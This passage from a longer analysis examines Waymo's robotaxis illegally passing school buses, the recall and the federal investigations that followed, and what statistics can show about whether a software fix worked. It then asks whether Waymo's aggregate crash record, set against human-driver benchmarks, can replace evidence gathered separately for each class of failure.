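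Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

In Austin, the school district's bus cameras recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company declined. On 1 December, a Waymo vehicle passed another bus whose lights had been flashing for almost a minute (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*).

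The district then lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district official saying that "another two or three violations" followed. By late January the Austin total was 23, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

The NTSB's preliminary findings on one of these incidents differ from the account in the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has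 not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

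### Which class the failures belong to

The law on stopping for school buses is written down, encounters with them are common, and a yellow bus with flashing lights is a familiar object. An unknown environment, changed infrastructure and a rare event are therefore poor explanations for a failure to stop. The remaining explanations are a wrong objective and non-linear behaviour.

The fault described in the recall report is a wrong objective. The prediction was probably wrong too, because a bus that is still loading children is not trying to leave. But the vehicle should have waited even if it had been in the bus's way, so the software already wrongly ranked clearing the bus's way above waiting before August. According to Waymo's report, the feature had existed earlier, and the behaviour appeared only with the new release.

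This explanation does not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations had another cause or an undetermined one. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the vehicle does not visibly stop or slow down, as it would if it had yielded before proceeding. In those cases, the vehicle may have failed to recognise the signals. That failure would be non-linear behaviour if small differences in light or angle caused it, or ordinary poor performance if the software regularly missed a particular type of signal.

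In the Atlanta case, Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Even if so, the car's objective may also have been at fault, because a careful driver who could not see the signals on a stopped school bus with children beside it would assume they were on.

The January incident fits none of the five classes well. The vehicle stopped correctly, and a person gave it wrong information. However, the system's design allowed one wrong answer to send the vehicle past a bus with its stop arms out. A rule requiring the vehicle to remain stopped while its cameras detect an extended arm would have prevented this, if the cameras did detect it.

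### One fault and the class behind it

Waymo's remedy fixes one conflict between two rules by making the vehicle wait for a school bus rather than clear the way. The vehicle could also put clearing the way ahead of obeying a red light or a police officer's signal, or waiting for a pedestrian on a crossing. To cover the whole class of failure, testers would place a bus or fire engine behind the vehicle in each of these situations and check that it still waits.

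They would also have to look for other causes of the same outcome. For school buses, they could vary the direction of approach, hide the signals behind another vehicle, use buses with different light patterns and have a remote worker give the wrong answer. Waymo's filing mentions "other enhancements to behavior around school buses", so the company changed more than the one priority. The filing does not list the changes or the tests.

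The test day in Austin was a sensible way to search for causes, since it used seven kinds of bus, but it could not show that violations had become rare. If each of the two cars approached a bus every five minutes, they made 96 approaches in four hours. By the rule of three, even no violations in 96 approaches would only show that the failure rate was below about 3%.

### Evidence that a fix worked

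Suppose the old software failed in 1 of 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and the developer wants to show that the new version fails in fewer than 1 of 10,000. For 95% confidence, the new version has to get through

3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 encounters

without a failure. In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer said that its vehicles handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. At 3,000 a week, 30,000 encounters take ten school weeks. Two weeks after Waymo completed the update, a vehicle passed the bus of 1 December. With one failure the requirement rises to about 47,000 encounters, or almost 16 weeks.

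A fix that just meets the target will usually fail this test. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 encounters without a failure is 5%, compared with 74% if the rate is 1 in 100,000. Developers therefore need either a fix that is considerably better than their target or more encounters.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring detects only a share *d* of them, the upper bound after *n* encounters without a detected failure is

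p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If half the failures go unnoticed, 30,000 encounters with no observed failure support only an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate. Unnoticed failures are also a reason for caution about Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March, because a vehicle gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation. The schools were also closed for part of that time.

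Mistakes by remote workers can also push the failure rate above the target. If vehicles request help in 2% of encounters, and workers wrongly tell them to proceed in 1% of those, the failure rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000 encounters. That is twice the permitted rate, even if the planner never makes a mistake.

### What "most incidents" can mean

Most incidents came after the remedy, but the period after it was also much longer, so the rate of violations may still have fallen. In a hypothetical example, a fleet had 20 incidents in 27,000 encounters during the nine weeks before the remedy and 30 incidents in 175,000 encounters during the school year after it. Most of the incidents happened after the remedy, although the rate fell from 1 in 1,350 encounters to about 1 in 5,800.

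Such a fix would have prevented many violations but still missed a target of 1 in 10,000. NHTSA can calculate the actual rates if Waymo supplied the number of encounters NHTSA requested. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates themselves.

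The comparison with human drivers also lacks a rate of violations per school bus encounter, which would settle the question. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the November updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025), but he gave no rates. Koopman calculates that 24 violations by a local fleet of 200 cars amount to 12%, whereas about 1% of Austin's human drivers have been caught. His figure is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and meets far more school buses than a private car does.

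Koopman's other comparison, between human drivers and Waymo's fleet, is harder to dismiss. He quotes an Austin school police official as saying that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's fleet received many tickets for the same offence because its vehicles share software that a ticket does not correct.

### How retraining breaks what worked

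A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training that improves its behaviour in one situation can change it in another. A hypothetical test of an old and a new version could produce these results:

| Situation | Tests | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junctions | 9,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Stopped school buses | 100 | 1 | 12 |
| Other | 900 | 9 | 8 |
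| **Total** | **10,000** | **100** | **70** |

The new version is 12 times as likely to fail at a school bus, a loss that engineers call a *regression*. A developer who looked only at total failures would still release the new version, because it has 30% fewer failures overall.

A change to one part of the software can also cause a regression in another part that was not changed. Suppose a planner makes a stopped vehicle drive on to clear the way for a bus whenever the predicted probability that the bus driver wants to move exceeds 0.5. The old prediction module gives a probability of 0.3 for a bus that is loading passengers, so the vehicle waits. A new module predicts traffic better on average but gives 0.6 for the same bus, so the unchanged planner makes the vehicle drive on. Waymo's account of the August release describes an interaction of this general kind but does not state whether the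 new prediction method was a learned component.

Koopman suspects that a move to end-to-end learning caused the problem, though he presents this as speculation. He had predicted that such systems would drive better in ordinary conditions but be hard to correct in unusual cases. The recall report supports only the narrower point that a change to prediction had consequences elsewhere. It does support his warning about mileage, since Waymo's vehicles had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault, and none of those miles tested that release.

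### What regression tests can detect

A regression test runs every new version on a fixed set of situations and compares the results with the previous version's. It works well for detecting sudden, large changes in situations the developer has already included. With 100 school-bus scenes in the set, the loss shown in the table would be obvious.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the new version still has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 school-bus scenes without a failure. A developer with a large fleet can replay tens of thousands of recorded encounters, but, as with recorded benchmarks, the other road users do not react to what the new version does.

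The test also has to run for long enough. The August fault appeared after the vehicle had stopped for the bus, so a test that ended at the stop would have missed it. Replaying the software alone cannot reproduce a remote worker's mistake, so the developer needs separate exercises with real staff.

### When to reopen the safety case

Developers release software too often to rebuild the whole safety case each time. They can instead reopen every claim whose evidence depended on the changed component or on any component that uses its output. While a new design for the passenger screen would reopen few claims, if any, a new prediction method would reopen every claim about yielding, including the claim that the vehicle waits for school buses.

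This rule saves less work with an end-to-end network, because developers may have to re-examine nearly every claim about driving behaviour after an update. A modular system has an advantage only if its developers have recorded which parts of the planner rely on which predictions.

An incident whose cause the safety case does not mention should reopen claims, just as a breached indicator should. The January incident is an example if Waymo's safety case assumed that remote workers identify school buses correctly. The fleet can keep driving while engineers gather new evidence if the developer has a temporary remedy that does not depend on the reopened claim.

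### New software, a different route or no service

A developer has broadly three ways to respond to a failure found on the road. For school buses they compare as follows:

| Remedy | What has to be right | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New software | The diagnosis of the cause | Other causes remain, or the update breaks something else |
| Routes that avoid scheduled bus stops | The list of stops and times | Buses run late or make unscheduled trips |
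| No service during bus hours | The clock and the school calendar | A vehicle meets a bus at another time of day |

Only new software can permanently fix the fault if the vehicles are to share the road with school buses. Waymo finished updating its vehicles eight weeks after the first known event, and all 12 citations related to the fault date from those eight weeks.

A routing restriction is quicker and keeps most of the service running. Koopman points out that school districts publish their stops and times, and that Austin has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. He also suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. This simple software change would help when the bus's signals are hidden, but not if the vehicle failed to recognise the bus.

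Withdrawing from part of the ODD is the most dependable remedy and the most expensive. The Austin school district wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., about eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo had restricted its service after the flooded-road incident and after its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, but for school buses it relied on the software fix, which it considered sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

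That decision was defensible in mid-November, when engineers had found a cause and removed it. It became much harder to defend after 1 December, because the new violation showed that either the fix was incomplete or there was another cause. By then, Waymo could not have had close to 30,000 violation-free encounters with the new software.

A complete withdrawal would leave the company without evidence that the fix works, because its vehicles would never meet a school bus. Koopman suggests putting trained drivers in the vehicles when they operate around school buses, which would solve this. The vehicles would keep meeting buses, and the driver would brake if the software tried to pass one. Each intervention would count as a software failure. At 3,000 encounters a week, the company would have its evidence after ten school weeks without an intervention, and could then remove the drivers.

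## Whether a good crash record can replace evidence by class

Waymo's driverless vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It is therefore tempting to skip the work of gathering separate evidence on each class of failure, on the following grounds:

1. The fleet has driven enough miles for its crash rate to be reliable.
2. Its injury crash rate is below that of comparable human drivers.
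3. Its future driving will resemble its past driving.
4. The software will stay the same in the ways that matter.
5. Crashes capture the harm that matters.

If all five premises hold, the fleet is acceptably safe and nobody needs to know how it fails.

Waymo does not argue that a good crash record can replace evidence by class. According to its Safety Impact Hub, the web page where it publishes crash rates, the company uses its safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough" and the crash record to check that judgement afterwards. But people rely on a similar argument whenever they answer a report about a closed lane or a school bus by quoting the fleet's average crash rate.

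### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (September 2026) reported that Waymo had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure comes from Waymo's safety hub, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

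| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using a Poisson distribution, with the human rate assumed to be exact.

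The fleet has clearly driven enough to show that its serious crash rate is well below the benchmark, but the 95% reduction is based on three crashes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in the edition with data through December 2025, which also implies three crashes. The figure improved because the fleet drove about 100 million more miles with no serious crash added to the count. Some serious crashes may still be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it has the police report. Two more would lower the reduction to 91%.

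Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately. One death is on record from September 2025. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell onto the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The fleet has almost reached the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but RAND assumed no deaths.

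### Comparisons by other researchers

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo says it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

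The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which reflect responsibility for a crash better than crash counts do. In the first, Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured drivers drove. The second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

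Waymo's advantage was hardly smaller over the newest cars, many of which also have automatic emergency braking. This helps to answer critics, mentioned by Infobae, who say that its advantage over an ageing national fleet mainly shows the value of such braking.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) conducted the most independent study, *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

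The similar result from IIHS strongly supports the overall claim because IIHS used a different method. But the data become thin once they are divided by type of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on only three crashes. Over its longer record, Waymo counts nine crashes with injured cyclists, where 65 would be expected at the human rate.

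IIHS had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because no other company publishes suitable figures. A good record at Waymo is no evidence about Zoox or Tesla. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

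### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark, and published benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely. The table compares the human injury rate in the IIHS study with Waymo's benchmark. The middle column shows the IIHS rate divided by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Humans, IIHS | Humans, IIHS, with unreported crashes | Humans, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's vehicles |
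|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two sources' benchmarks agree almost exactly for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high for San Francisco. Most of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its vehicles work. Waymo's choice is more suitable in principle, but against the lower benchmark its vehicles would have 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco instead of 90%.

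Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls that bar "way too low". The UN rules adopted in June require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their rate of serious crashes were half the average, Waymo's 95% reduction would become 90%, and their rate would have to be far lower still to erase the difference.

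Empty vehicles also lower the injury rate, because nobody inside can be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the fleet drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymo vehicles caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. But Waymo points out that airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes, and these do not depend on whether anyone is on board, so empty vehicles probably explain at most a small part of the lower injury rate.

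So the premise about human drivers holds for Waymo on surface streets, although the exact percentage is uncertain. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes in the study period proves little. In 271 million miles, it would have about six. A fleet with half the human risk would have about three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

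### A dangerous class inside a safe average

Suppose the human risk per mile is 1 in all kinds of driving. An automated fleet has a risk of 0.1 in 99.9% of its driving and 50 in the remaining 0.1%, which might be miles near lane closures. Its total risk is

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.15

The fleet is 85% safer than human drivers overall, but near closures it is 50 times as dangerous as they are. Only one in a thousand of its miles is driven near closures, yet those miles account for a third of its risk.

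Waymo's 95% reduction could be consistent with a similar pattern. A relative risk of 0.02 in 99.9% of driving and 30 in the remaining 0.1% would average about 0.05, which is a 95% reduction. The record contains no evidence that Waymo has such a weakness, but three serious crashes are too few to rule it out.

Waymo divides its crashes into types, such as intersection crashes and crashes with pedestrians. These types describe who or what collided, not why the system failed. If one vehicle drove into a closed lane and hit a road worker, and another hit a pedestrian because its perception software lost track of the pedestrian in low sun, both would count as pedestrian crashes. The number of pedestrian crashes could fall while one of these problems got worse.

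### New roads and new releases

In the same example, an expansion of the service could raise the share of dangerous miles from 0.1% to 1%. The total risk would then be

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.6

The fleet would be only 40% safer than human drivers, although its software had not changed. At a share of 1.8%, it would be no safer than human drivers.

Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few freeway miles. The 271 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence about the roads on which its vehicles entered closed lanes. The cities in the comparison also get hardly any snow, so neither the human nor the Waymo figures include it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo has yet to enter.

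A system can still perform well in a new city. In the IIHS study, Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers', by 3%, but that figure came from only two crashes. In Waymo's longer record, its injury crash rate in Austin is 84% below the benchmark. The average across cities is a reasonable first guess at the crash rate in a similar new city, but a much poorer one for a new type of road.

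The software also changes. Marko and colleagues argue that developers have to keep improving highly automated vehicles after release, if only to deal with new signs, traffic rules and security weaknesses. Waymo's hub combines data from all software releases, because splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain.

How quickly a bad release shows up in a crash record depends on the type of crash. Waymo said its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its figures to December 2025. If a release doubled the injury crash rate, there would be about 21 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 11, and Waymo's engineers would probably notice. If a release made serious crashes ten times as frequent, there would be about two in four weeks, and adding them to the earlier record would still leave the fleet's serious crash rate 92% below the human benchmark.

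Safety does not appear to have declined overall so far. Comparing the two editions of the hub gives about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the latest 100 million miles, down from 0.71 before. But these figures don't reflect the fault that made vehicles drive past stopped school buses, which arrived with a release during 2025, because it caused no known collision.

### Harm that the crash count leaves out

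Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its vehicle. Police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so a different rule for Waymo would make the comparison unfair. But the comparison would apparently omit the crash behind the stopped Waymo on US Route 101, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

Counting every reported contact would not be an improvement, because scrapes would dominate the count and it would still leave out the incident in which a Waymo delayed an ambulance during San Francisco's power failure. Infobae cites federal reports of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but in 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

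Regulators do not wait for injuries before acting. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways after closed-lane incidents that hurt nobody. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design defect behind a pattern of incidents, and has not historically weighed that defect against the vehicle's overall safety. This approach is sensible for closed lanes, because if one in 100 entries into a closed lane ends in severe harm, as the airport example assumed, a regulator who waited for an injury would probably let dozens of vehicles drive towards road crews first.

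### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off at an elementary school. Waymo said the vehicle braked hard as soon as the child began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

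The model represents a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", a more demanding comparison than the average driver. If Waymo's figures are right, the child's injury was probably less severe than it would have been with that driver, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

But the comparison concerns the driver's reaction after the child appeared, and seems to assume that the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past double-parked cars at a school. With constant braking *b* over a distance *d*, a car that starts at speed *v* reaches the child at a speed *u* given by

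u² = v² − 2bd

For the vehicle's slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, the term 2bd is 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, the vehicle would have stopped in time from √253, or about 16 mph. For the human in Waymo's comparison, 2bd is 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver could have stopped from about 10 mph. Waymo's software therefore had a much larger margin than a human at any given speed, but driving 1 or 2 mph slower might have avoided the collision. This calculation ignores how the child's movement would have changed the timing.

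If 17 mph was too fast for that street, the failure was one of wrong objectives, because the vehicle detected the child promptly and braked as designed. Nolte and colleagues described the same hazard in their example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. The right speed cannot be determined from the fleet's crash record. The fleet had seven crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and this crash is presumably one of the seven.

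NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Neither appears to have published a conclusion, so the account of the vehicle's speed and braking still comes from Waymo.

### Positive risk balance and its critics

*Positive risk balance* means that a technology causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as one of several conditions for automated driving.

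Defenders of relying on the crash record make a serious moral argument that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and cites a RAND study that found earlier deployment could prevent more harm than waiting for a much safer system. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data to mid-2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) presents his findings as the case for a public health breakthrough. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Smart Cities Dive also quotes him warning against overreactions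 to "a single viral video".

Waymo estimates that stopping its service for six months would lead to more than 20 additional serious-injury crashes. The estimate assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. If only half do, because the rest are driven empty or with passengers who would not have travelled by car, the fleet prevents one serious crash about every 19 days. Koopman and Widen add that some passengers would otherwise have used public transport, which is far safer than human driving. The benefit is therefore smaller than Waymo estimates, but it is probably still large enough that regulators should take its loss into account when considering any broad ban.

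Koopman and Widen object to using positive risk balance as the only criterion. They imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, so that people who never chose to ride in the vehicles bear more of the risk. In their second example, a system rolls through stop signs, which prevents enough rear-end collisions to lower total harm. They think people would still see that system as unreasonably risky, and that its developer could be liable for negligence if it hit an undetected pedestrian. On this view, average safety does not excuse recklessness in a particular situation, just as a surgeon's good survival rate does not excuse operating drunk.

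Koopman and Widen therefore propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet together. These can include a positive risk balance, limits on particular risks, and limits on harm to particular groups. According to Infobae, Koopman also thinks aggregate safety dashboards may be public relations material that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

Waymo's figures show injury crashes down 93% with pedestrians, 86% with cyclists and 82% with motorcyclists, not the shift of risk onto pedestrians that Koopman and Widen imagine. But the figures do not separately list road workers, firefighters or children getting off school buses, whom several of the known failures put at risk.

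The two sides disagree less when a dangerous situation is easy to avoid. In the example with a total risk of 0.15, keeping the fleet away from the dangerous 0.1% of its driving would cut the total by a third, to about 0.10, and keep nearly all the benefit that defenders of early deployment care about. If nobody knows which miles are dangerous, the only dependable restriction is a broad one, such as a ban on all freeways, and the harm caused by delay becomes a much stronger objection. Tests on closures, school buses and officers' signals can identify those miles, but a crash record with three serious crashes cannot.
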